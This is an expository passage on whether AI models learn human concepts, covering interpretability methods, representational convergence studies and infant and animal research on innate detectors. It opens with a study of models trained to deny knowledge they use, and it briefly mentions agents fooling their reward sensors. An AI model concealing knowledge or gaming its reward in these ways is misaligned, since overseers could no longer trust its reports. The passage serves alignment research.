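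Questioning a model can work better than inspecting its internals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. Another language model then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective ones supplied the opening words of an answer and let the trained model continue. A designer who wants to know whether a model has an ordinary human concept should therefore try this technique before anything more elaborate. It is less likely to help with a concept that has no human name, since the model would have no words for it.

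*MechELK* (2026) locates activations that may contain an answer, alters them to check that they affect the output, and then strengthens them so that the model outputs the answer. It reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. The false alarm rate matters just as much, because a method that reported hidden knowledge in every case would score 100%. In the other 21.7% of cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge or the method may have missed it. Every negative result in a test for ontology restriction has the same ambiguity.

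Other researchers train a decoder to answer questions in ordinary language about a network's activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites LatentQA and Activation Oracles as examples, but instead trains a second personality inside the model to report what the model knows. It cites evidence that a model explains its own computations better than other models explain them.

These decoders closely resemble the reporter in the vault, so they have the same weakness. A decoder trained on questions that people can answer might reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer as a person would. An experimenter could use quirky models to check for this, by training the decoder on Alice's questions and testing it on Bob's. This check would cover only questions whose answers the experimenter knows.

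### Sparse autoencoders don't give a unique list

Researchers would like a complete list of what a network represents so that they can find concepts nobody thought to test for. Sparse autoencoders once seemed likely to provide one. Each pattern that an autoencoder learns, called a *feature*, would correspond to one of the network's basic concepts.

A sparse autoencoder can lack a feature for a concept that the network represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder may learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Training favours the nine because it rewards using few features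 at a time. Anyone who searched the nine for "blue" would find no separate feature for it, although the network does represent blue.

Leask and colleagues found that, in real networks, a small autoencoder can miss concepts and a larger one can combine several into a single feature. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same activations. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, so it had been missing that information. Others resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's features at once. When they trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, it split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task.

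The list of features also changes when the autoencoder's size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each feature in one with a feature in the other and counted the two as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of no more than about 46 degrees. This is a fairly loose standard, though unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. For Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared, compared with 42% for a much smaller model.

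The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more were trained. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger autoencoders had a smaller share of their features in common, while longer training and an older design increased that share.

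Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the small language model GPT-2. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. This doesn't contradict the lower figures, since these autoencoders were smaller and the matching rule compared only one of each feature's two directions.

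The unstable features mattered less to the network. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstructed activations and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often represented phrases and broader groups of meanings. Although the individual features changed from run to run, together they covered nearly the same region of the activation space each time, just as different axes can describe the same plane in the example of the paperclip's length and thickness.

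This suggests that designers should compare groups of features across several runs instead of relying on single features from one. But a feature that appears in 5% of runs still has about a 60% chance of being absent from ten independent runs, so a designer who found no feature for human fear in ten runs would have only weak evidence that the restriction had worked. A probe trained on examples of frightened and calm people would be a better test, because it could detect fear even if every autoencoder had divided it among other features.

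## Observations of which concepts trained models share and keep

If networks acquired human concepts without being taught them, loading an ontology would be easy and restricting one would be hard. Researchers can look for signs of this by comparing networks that different groups have already trained for their own purposes. They can compare which inputs produce similar activations within each network. Comparing the activations one by one wouldn't work, because two networks may have different numbers of them, and activations in the same position have no special connection.

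### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that predicts either well enough should recover the same world behind them. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar claim about minds in general.

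One comparison of a vision network with a language model used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Each picture was matched with the ten other pictures that the vision network represented most similarly, and its caption with the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. If four of those captions belong to those pictures, that picture's score is 0.4. The overall score is the average across all the pictures.

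Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with vision networks. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that did well on more visual tasks were more alike, while the weaker ones differed from one another. But the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance in a set of 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

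"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why different models' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The paper also argues mathematically that if a learner is trained to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't, its measure of similarity between a and b approaches log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] plus a constant. For example, if two things each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.1%, they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, so their similarity approaches log 10 plus that constant. If everything had exactly one picture and one word, these ratios would be the same in pictures and in text, so a learner trained on pictures and a learner trained on text would arrive at the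 same similarities.

Colour words come close to this ideal. The similarities between colours that a network learns from text resemble those learned from pictures, and both resemble the similarities people perceive. But a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description leaves out much of what people see in an eclipse. When pictures and text contain different information, the argument no longer guarantees that the learners will agree.

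### Calibrated scores and larger samples

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Some similarity measures use all the activations at once, and a network with thousands of activations and only 1,024 inputs will show some similarity to an unrelated network by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score by luck, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

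To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and recalculated the best match each time. They set a threshold t that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then replaced each real score s with (s − t)/(1 − t), or with zero if s was below t. With a threshold of 0.20, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.125.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a common measure that uses the similarities among all the inputs, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured shared neighbours instead, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement or the distances. They say the trend in overall arrangement "largely disappears", which is a little strong because a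 correlation of 0.45 is still moderate.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixes two questions. Shared neighbours test which items are related, while the overall measures also depend on how far apart the items are. They devised an overall measure that ignores the size of the distances. For each network, they link the two closest items, then the next closest pair that isn't already connected, and continue until a single tree joins all n items with n − 1 links. The score is the share of links the two trees have in common. After calibration, this score also rose with the models' ability, so the convergence isn't confined to close neighbours.

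The agreement weakened when the networks also had to agree on the lengths of the links. A shared link then counts for exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ), where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two networks and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1 but for less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. Even a 1% difference reduces it to 0.37 when τ is 0.01, and the strictest setting of τ is a hundred times smaller still. Hardly any pair of separately trained networks could pass such a test, so the flat trend there is unsurprising and less informative than the results at tolerant settings.

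The sample size is a more serious difficulty. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision network is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption that names the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set from 1,024 to 15 million, and the score for agreement between vision and language models on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement.

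The lower score is still thousands of times the chance level, which had fallen to less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. The score stayed stable when they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the set as the set grew. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, so this shows agreement about broad categories. The original test also used about 1% of its pictures as neighbours.

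They also tested whether the captions left too much out. Longer captions improved the agreement between vision and language models up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, where it levelled off well below the agreement between two vision networks. They conclude that both kinds of network represent fine detail but arrange it differently. However, fine distinctions within categories can't be the whole explanation. When they ranked pictures by similarity within a single category, vision and language models reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision networks, but only 51–58% when they ranked all the pictures together.

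The link between language models' ability and their similarity to vision networks has also weakened. Among 55 language models, recent ones no longer became more similar to a fixed family of vision networks as they improved at reasoning and general knowledge, though the trend partly continued on older tests of common sense and word prediction. The vision networks might be limiting the measured similarity, since only the language models were improving.

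Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained parameters scored 0.864 on centered kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. An untrained network can score high because it still gives similar activations to sentences that contain the same words. A high score alone therefore can't show that two models have learned the same concepts. Calibration also greatly reduced the trend in this measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the score depends on the test data too, and the results with the enlarged picture set confirm this.

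*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures of similarity can't establish which category a representation stands for, even with better statistics. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Suppose one network has the category *paperclip* and another has *paperclip or hairpin*. If the test contains no hairpins, the two may arrange the pictures identically. A designer can therefore expect a network to separate stationery from animals without special effort, but has much less reason to expect it to draw the boundary of *paperclip* where people do.

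### Comparing models with people

If networks agreed on concepts that people don't have, their agreement would not make loading easy. The odd-one-out task that Muttenthaler and colleagues used to retrain vision models can also be used to compare a model's concepts with people's. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models and from *multimodal* models, which handle pictures as well as text. These choices covered less than half a percent of the more than one billion possible triples of the 1,854 objects used.

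The researchers used these choices to derive a list of 66 numbers for each object, with similar lists for objects the models tended to group together. The lists were stable, predicted choices, and grouped the objects much as people do. Xinhua (2025) reports that the 66 dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, and that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's. These results are good evidence of how the models answer, but less direct evidence of how they represent objects when they aren't being asked about them, since a model trained on a lot of text about animals and furniture could predict which answer a person would give.

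In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the internal representations of more than 40 language models with human categories. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash. They used the k-means algorithm to sort each model's representations of the items into as many groups as people used, then scored the match with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

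The models' initial word embeddings scored about 0.45 on average, and the best later layers about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Much older methods, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, did about as well as modern models. Broad human categories therefore seem easy to learn from text, even without a large model.

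The models did much worse on typicality. For most of them, an item's closeness to its category correlated with people's typicality ratings at below 0.2. These correlations come from the initial embeddings, before the model has processed any context, so they may understate what the whole model represents.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do and lose nuance as a result. They score a set of categories by adding its complexity, in bits, to a multiple of how spread out the items are within each category. Lower scores are better. Complexity is the amount of information an item's category gives about which item it is. Eight items split into two equal groups give log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit, and four equal groups give 2 bits. The models' groups scored better than the human ones. But the spread is measured by distances between representations,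 and k-means, which produced the models' groups, chooses groups to make that spread small. Human categories were very unlikely to score better, so the result is little evidence of whether people's concepts are inefficient.

How well a language model's concepts match people's also depends on the kind of concept. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, by Xu, Peng and colleagues, compared about 4,442 word meanings in people and in language models. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on emotion and other aspects of meaning that don't depend on the body, but less well on sensation and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the improvement was associated with its training on pictures. An agent trained on text might therefore understand why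 someone is angry better than what it feels like to bend a paperclip. So human psychology, which some designers want to keep out of an agent's ontology, is among the things models learn best from text.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports the same view. It reports that when language models inferred concepts from their prompts, their representations converged on a structure that stayed much the same across contexts, predicted people's judgments and resembled brain activity.

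### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

Del Rivo expects the outcome to depend on the kind of concept. Besides everyday and theoretical concepts, *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* discusses *specialised* ones, which people invent for a particular purpose. For example, the concept of a pawn is useful only to chess players, and nobody would think of it just by studying pieces of wood. Del Rivo thinks an advanced AI would invent many such concepts for activities people have never conceptualised, and that this could defeat attempts to interpret it.

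AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond what humans knew about chess. They showed positions illustrating these concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, all of whom became better at solving positions of the same kind.

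This supports Del Rivo's prediction that a powerful system will form specialised concepts that people lack, but it counts against the more worrying idea that people couldn't understand them. However, the researchers could only teach concepts they had managed to extract, so the study doesn't show whether AlphaZero has others that no grandmaster could learn. The study also included only four players. And finding the right moves doesn't prove that a grandmaster has acquired AlphaZero's concept, because a more familiar idea might lead to the same moves in those positions.

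AlphaZero's designers gave it part of its ontology, namely the board, the pieces and the rules, so whatever it discovered was a new pattern among things people had already named. People would find it much harder to learn from a system with novel concepts in a field where they haven't agreed on the basic objects.

The evidence fits fairly well with Del Rivo's prediction that learners will keep everyday concepts as they improve. The larger models in Shani and colleagues' comparison showed no sign of losing human categories, and GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-3.5 was. But none of these models was far better than people at recognising dogs, so the comparisons don't test his prediction where it would be most interesting.

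Theoretical concepts remain almost untested. The orbit transformer failed to use Newton's force reliably, but it fell short of human physics, so its failure is weak evidence about what a learner that had surpassed human physics would do. A closer test would repeat the AlphaZero study with a system that predicts physical experiments better than any existing theory, to see whether physicists could learn its concepts.

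### When concepts appear and disappear

A model that shares human concepts at one point may not keep them as it continues to learn. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed two language models from the Pythia family through training, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion. They used 32 of the 154 training snapshots that Pythia's developers had published for each model.

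They used a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of all 32 snapshots at once. It learns a single list of features, but gives each feature a separate pattern of activations in each snapshot. If the pattern is strong, the model has the feature at that point, and if it is close to zero, the model doesn't. Probes gave similar results, with fewer errors in the snapshots where the probed feature's pattern was stronger.

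Some features were present in the random starting parameters. They weakened suddenly around step 128 of 143,000, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models mainly learned how common each word is and which words tend to follow which. Features that respond to the previous word appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, the more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

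Most features lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots once they had formed. That is a high share, because the snapshots are concentrated at the start of training. Even a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would appear in only 21 of the 32, or 66%. But the crosscoder is somewhat biased towards this result, because it describes every snapshot with the same features. A concept whose boundaries moved slightly could therefore look like one lasting feature. If *person* gradually stopped covering corporations, the crosscoder might not reveal the change. Another crosscoder might also divide the activations differently, as separately trained sparse autoencoders do.

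The place where a model stores a concept changed much more than the list of concepts. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier patterns. After that, they turned slowly enough to remain recognisable at the end of training. In 57 snapshots of a different model, OLMo-7B, Shani and colleagues found that categories formed quickly, and then the processing of meaning shifted from the later layers to the middle ones.

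A model can also replace the features it uses for a task. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", it has to connect the verb with "teachers" and ignore "desk". Ge and colleagues found that features for plural nouns appeared before features for phrases like "near the desk". Three of the later features were each, in turn, the most important for the task. If designers had tied an agent's goal to the first of these three, further training would have broken the connection, even as the agent got better at grammar.

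Other studies describe a similar progression. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which also used Pythia, features for particular words gave way to features for whole grammatical classes. This continued after the model's accuracy had stopped improving, so a model may go on reorganising its concepts without any change in its scores. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) followed a model learning English and Japanese. The model first developed features for meanings within each language, and later features that responded to corresponding words in both.

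### What fine-tuning changes

Designers are more likely to want to lock a model's concepts during fine-tuning than during pretraining. Fine-tuning might change the concepts themselves or only how the model uses them. Mallen and colleagues' fine-tuning seems mostly to have changed how their quirky models used the information they represented, while narrow fine-tuning apparently damaged the orbit transformer's representation of physics.

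Huh and colleagues observed another case in CLIP, a vision network trained on pictures paired with captions. CLIP's representations were more similar to those of language models than other vision networks' were, but the similarity fell after CLIP was fine-tuned on a standard set of labelled pictures. The new task apparently moved CLIP's representations away from those encouraged by the captions, though the similarity score doesn't show whether any particular concept was lost.

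To see whether a model keeps a concept, researchers have to follow individual features through fine-tuning. Anthropic introduced a method for this, stage-wise model diffing, and *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to a model with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories. For a concept such as *person*, an experimenter could train a probe before fine-tuning and apply it unchanged afterwards, then train a new probe on the fine-tuned model. If the old probe failed and the new one succeeded, the model's representation of the concept would have changed. If both succeeded but the model behaved differently, only the model's use of the concept would have changed. The experimenter should include borderline cases, such as corporations and chimpanzees, because fine-tuning could shift the concept's boundary without affecting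 clear cases.

For a designer who wants to lock an ontology, these results suggest tracking what a feature responds to instead of freezing its pattern of activations. If the rest of the network kept learning, a frozen pattern might soon stand for nothing in particular. Timing would also matter, because a lock imposed on Pythia soon after step 1,000 would have come before most of its context-dependent features formed, while a lock imposed at the end of training would protect whatever concepts the model had by then, including mistaken ones. The studies give some hope that ordinary learning leaves many established concepts in place, but they don't show that those concepts would survive a discovery that gave the model a reason to abandon them, which is the case Del Rivo worries about.

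### Why agreement among similar models proves little about others

Nearly all of these networks were built and trained in similar ways. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, and most use the same basic architecture. Vision networks learn from photographs that people chose to take. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and prefer designs that suit the available computer chips. Agreement among fifty such models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent learners would be.

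Even within this group, the argument for convergence applies only to systems that must do many things well. Huh and colleagues accept that a system that predicts protein shapes may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and that shortcuts may serve a narrow task better than an accurate picture of the world. The physics-only agent would have a narrow task, as the orbit transformer did.

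The findings may differ again for agents that act. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly begun to test for convergence in world models that predict the results of actions, which are the kind a paperclip maximizer would need.

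## Evidence from infants and animals

Nearly all children come to represent other people and to care about some of them, although their genes could not specify which neurons will end up representing a person. Designers likewise cannot specify, before training a network, which parts of it will represent a person. If human development still produces the concept of a person and attaches motives to it fairly reliably, designers might be able to copy the method. Alignment researchers disagree about what that method is, and most of the relevant experiments study infants, chicks and monkeys.

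### Turner's argument about the genome

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The engineer hopes to write a utility function that counts the trees in the AI's world model, but before training, nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees, or in what form. Turner argues that the genome faces the same obstacle. It can't specify a circuit that activates exactly when someone thinks about death, her family, or cheating on her partner. It also can't contain a routine that adjusts her values when she learns that animals are made of cells.

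Genes shape the whole brain indirectly, much as engineers shape a network by choosing its training algorithm and data. They can also act directly on the senses, because the nerve cells leaving the eye are in predictable places. Turner accepts that a built-in detector for cute faces could be wired to those cells and produce reward, but he doubts that anything similar connects to most learned concepts.

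Turner argues that a circuit could not reliably find the concept of a person by checking a fixed place in the brain, even if learned concepts usually form in predictable areas, with edges in one, shapes in the next, and people somewhere beyond. People blind from birth care about other people, but their brains are organised very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person. This is a good argument against a circuit that looks in one fixed location, but a weaker one against a circuit that finds a concept by what activates it, as a probe does. Turner allowed that evolution might have found some such workaround, but put the chance below 4%. He later raised his estimate of the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events to 8%, then cut it to 3%, partly because of an argument from the 1950s that traced chicks' supposedly innate pecking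 to movements they make inside the egg.

One commenter thinks evolution solved the problem by what he calls proxy matching. A simple innate circuit responds to something that usually accompanies the intended thing, and a learned circuit gradually takes over. For a chick, the proxy is roughly any large moving object that stays nearby, which is normally a parent but can be a human or a glider. Turner replies that imprinting relies on sensory cues, which were always accessible, and that he can't think of a proxy for something as abstract as being cheated. The commenter suggests a two-step proxy for jealousy. Attraction first fixes attention on a particular person, and innate responses to gaze, smiles and touch then help identify when that person is attracted to somebody else. Nobody in the discussion offers an experiment that tests this.

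### Byrnes's account of innate detectors

*Intro to brain-like AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022) explains in more detail how a crude detector could lead to a learned concept. It divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and begins with no knowledge of the world, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are specified by genes. If an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid, your understanding of the remark is a pattern in the learning part, and that pattern somehow has to trigger an innate reaction in the steering part.

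Byrnes's simplest example is a gosling, which follows whatever suitable object it saw between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that a simple image detector in the brainstem responds to anything roughly like a mother, including boots and boxes. Its response trains a small predictor, which receives richer visual information, to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing. This training stops after the critical period, so the predictor keeps responding to that particular object. The genes specify where the predictor's output goes, so innate circuits can use it to reward the gosling for staying close.

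The predictor is in effect a probe inside the brain, and the crude detector supplies its labels. Byrnes and Turner both think that genes work through the senses, so they disagree less than it first appears. One of Turner's collaborators expects engineers to be able to guide an AI's values by similarly indirect means.

Byrnes extends the idea to people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking would together produce a signal that roughly means "another person". Predictors would learn which concepts are active when the signal occurs, so that later just thinking of someone could produce it. But a predictor that learned all the time would learn to associate Taylor Swift with alarm if a spider appeared while you were daydreaming about her. To prevent this, Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider and lets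 the predictor learn only while attention is on what the eyes see.

Byrnes calls the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid in my mind", but is less sure of the later steps, which explain how we register other people's feelings. The revised preprint of May 2026 still presents the account as a sketch. He originally used envy to illustrate a social instinct, but now suspects it may not be specifically social.

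A reader of the gosling example raised a difficulty that also affects artificial networks. If the learned representations keep changing after the critical period, a predictor that no longer learns will become less accurate. It could keep learning from its own confident judgments, but Byrnes thinks this might cause it to drift until it responds to patterns in noise. He suggests that an older goose may switch to another mechanism, such as a preference for familiar geese.

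### Newborns and newly hatched chicks

Human newborns seem to have some crude preference of the kind Byrnes needs. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) moved head-shaped patterns slowly past babies in their first hour of life and measured how far the babies turned their eyes and heads to follow. The babies followed a schematic face further than a scrambled one, which confirmed a disputed result from 1975. The preference declined during the second month. On Johnson's interpretation, older parts of the brain direct the first looks, and the cortex takes over once it has learned from them.

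Later tests cast doubt on whether this is a preference for faces. Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion (2004) found that newborns preferred scrambled faces with more features in the upper half to ones with more in the lower half, but showed no preference for a real face over a top-heavy scrambled one. These results matter a great deal for the question of whether babies are born with the concept of a face, but much less for Byrnes's account, because most of the top-heavy patterns that appear over a cot are faces, so a detector for such patterns would still supply mostly correct labels.

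Chicks have a comparable preference for the way animals move. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them animations made only of points of light. Although the chicks had never seen anything before, they tended to approach points that moved like the joints of a walking animal. They did this for a walking cat as well as a walking hen, so the preference can't come from a built-in concept of a mother. It would bring a chick close to something alive, which on most farms is a hen, and the chick would then learn what she looks like through imprinting.

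### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Researchers can't keep human babies from seeing faces, but two groups have done this with monkeys. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When he then showed them photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of both species apart. He next let each monkey see only human or only monkey faces for a month. The monkeys soon became good at telling apart only faces of the species they had seen, and had marked difficulty regaining the ability with the other species. Sugita concluded that monkeys begin with a broad prototype of a face, which experience narrows during a sensitive period.

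Arcaro, Schade and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017). They raised three macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks to hide their own faces, and compared them with four raised normally. The adult macaque brain has several small areas, called face patches, that respond more to faces than to other objects. These develop gradually over the first five or six months of life. All the normally raised monkeys had them by 200 days, while the deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent responses or none.

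The effect of the deprivation was specific, since the deprived monkeys still had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. Their hand areas were on average larger than those of the other monkeys. In 19 pictures that included both faces and hands, all four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues inferred that monkeys have to learn to look at faces.

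The two studies measured different things, which explains part of the conflict. A monkey may be able to tell faces apart without having a specialised area for them, and the relevant regions in the deprived monkeys did respond to faces, though less than to hands or objects. Research on an artificial network gives this some support. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used data filtering to remove every picture containing a face from a network's training data. The network could still recognise and distinguish faces, and it formed units that favoured them, though these were less specialised than usual. Good performance with faces is therefore weak evidence of an innate prototype.

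The gaze results are harder to reconcile. Arcaro and colleagues point out that, by Sugita's own statistics, his deprived monkeys' preference for faces over objects was not significant, although it was in his other monkeys. But a non-significant result in a small group doesn't show there was no preference. Sugita also compared faces with objects, whereas Arcaro's team compared them mainly with hands. People wearing gloves had fed the deprived monkeys and played with them every day, so these monkeys could have had a mild built-in interest in faces and a much stronger learned interest in hands.

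Age and species may matter too. Arcaro's team first showed its deprived monkeys pictures of faces when they were 90 days old, and an early preference might have faded by then, as it does in human babies. The team replies that a preference that needs experience to survive is hard to distinguish from a learned one. This is fair, but Byrnes's account requires only a brief preference. *Face processing in animal models* reports that Sugita used Japanese macaques, whereas Arcaro's team used rhesus macaques, which react differently to the faces of other species. It also reports that rhesus infants raised without faces already showed signs of a coarse representation of faces at three weeks.

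Most plausibly, monkeys are born with at most a weak, general bias towards faces, and they need to see faces to develop the specialised areas. Both groups also found that timing matters. In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review, Arcaro and Livingstone report that face areas in deprived monkeys never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys had lived among faces.

Arcaro's team also explain why the face patches of normal monkeys are always in about the same place. At birth, the visual areas already contain a map of the visual field. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the part of the map that handles the centre of gaze, and the patches form there. If this is right, a concept can have a predictable location even though no gene specifies it. But a circuit that relied on that location would have failed to pick out faces in the deprived monkeys,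 because the area there responded less to faces than to hands or objects. Turner made a similar argument about people born blind.

### Learning about hands from objects that move

A computer program shows that one crude cue can be enough to teach a specific concept. Hands are hard to learn about from ordinary video because they are small in the picture and constantly change shape. Gaze direction is harder still because the visible differences are slight, but infants begin to follow other people's gaze between three and six months of age. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012), a program learned about both from videos of people moving about and handling things, with no labels for hands or gaze direction.

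The program starts with a detector for *mover events*, in which a moving patch of the image reaches a still patch, which then moves or changes. A hand picking up a cup and a ball hitting a skittle are both mover events. The detector has no built-in information about fingers or skin. But in videos of people, what moves other things is usually a hand, so the program can save the image around each event and learn what these images have in common. It also learns where hands tend to be relative to the rest of the body, which helps it find hands in new shapes.

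Some of the saved images will be wrong, but a crude cue can be wrong fairly often as long as it isn't wrong in the same way each time. Suppose 80 of every 100 images show a hand, and the other 20 show twenty different things, such as a door or a rolling ball. Only hands recur often enough for the program to learn them. If the other 20 all showed the family cat's paw, the program might well learn the concept *hand or paw*.

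Mover events also let the program learn the direction of gaze, because people usually look at an object as they take hold of it. At the start of each event, the program extracts an image of the person's face and pairs it with the direction from the face to the point of contact. After enough of these pairs, it can estimate where a person is looking from a new image of a face. Ullman's team tested this on 700 images of eight people, each time leaving the person being tested out of the training data. The Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* describes the accuracy as close to that of adults under similar conditions. However, the program starts with a face detector, which helps it considerably. It also mainly models head direction, according to Ullman's slides for CBMM, a research centre at MIT.

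According to a summary by Bownds (2012), even the most powerful learning models of the time did not learn about hands automatically, and the program's concepts did not emerge without its built-in bias. Networks since trained on vast numbers of captioned pictures learn much about hands from the captions, so a built-in bias is no longer the only way to load the concept, though it still requires no labels and far less data. But the program has no goals, and recognising a hand or a glance is only a small part of having the concept of a person.

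### Building a similar mechanism into an agent

Designers could try the same arrangement on an artificial agent. They would give it a crude detector for people, based perhaps on voices and self-propelled movement, and use the detector's output to train a predictor on the agent's internal activations. The predictor's output could then affect the agent's reward. This form of goal binding would not require anyone to read the agent's world model.

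The gosling that follows a box shows how much this depends on the agent's surroundings. It worked in evolution because there was a mother near almost every nest and there were faces around almost every infant. An agent trained today might encounter more recorded voices and chatbots than living people, and its predictor could learn to detect those instead. A capable agent, unlike a goose, could also make things that the predictor scores higher than any real person, just as AIXI would show its webcam pictures of diamonds.

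Natural selection also had very many attempts. Animals whose innate cues led them to the wrong objects left fewer descendants, so the cues that survive today are those that happened to work. Turner points out that engineers will have very few attempts with a highly capable AI, although, unlike evolution, they can plan ahead. They can also test cues on weaker systems first, but a cue that works for a weak learner may fail for one that represents the world differently.

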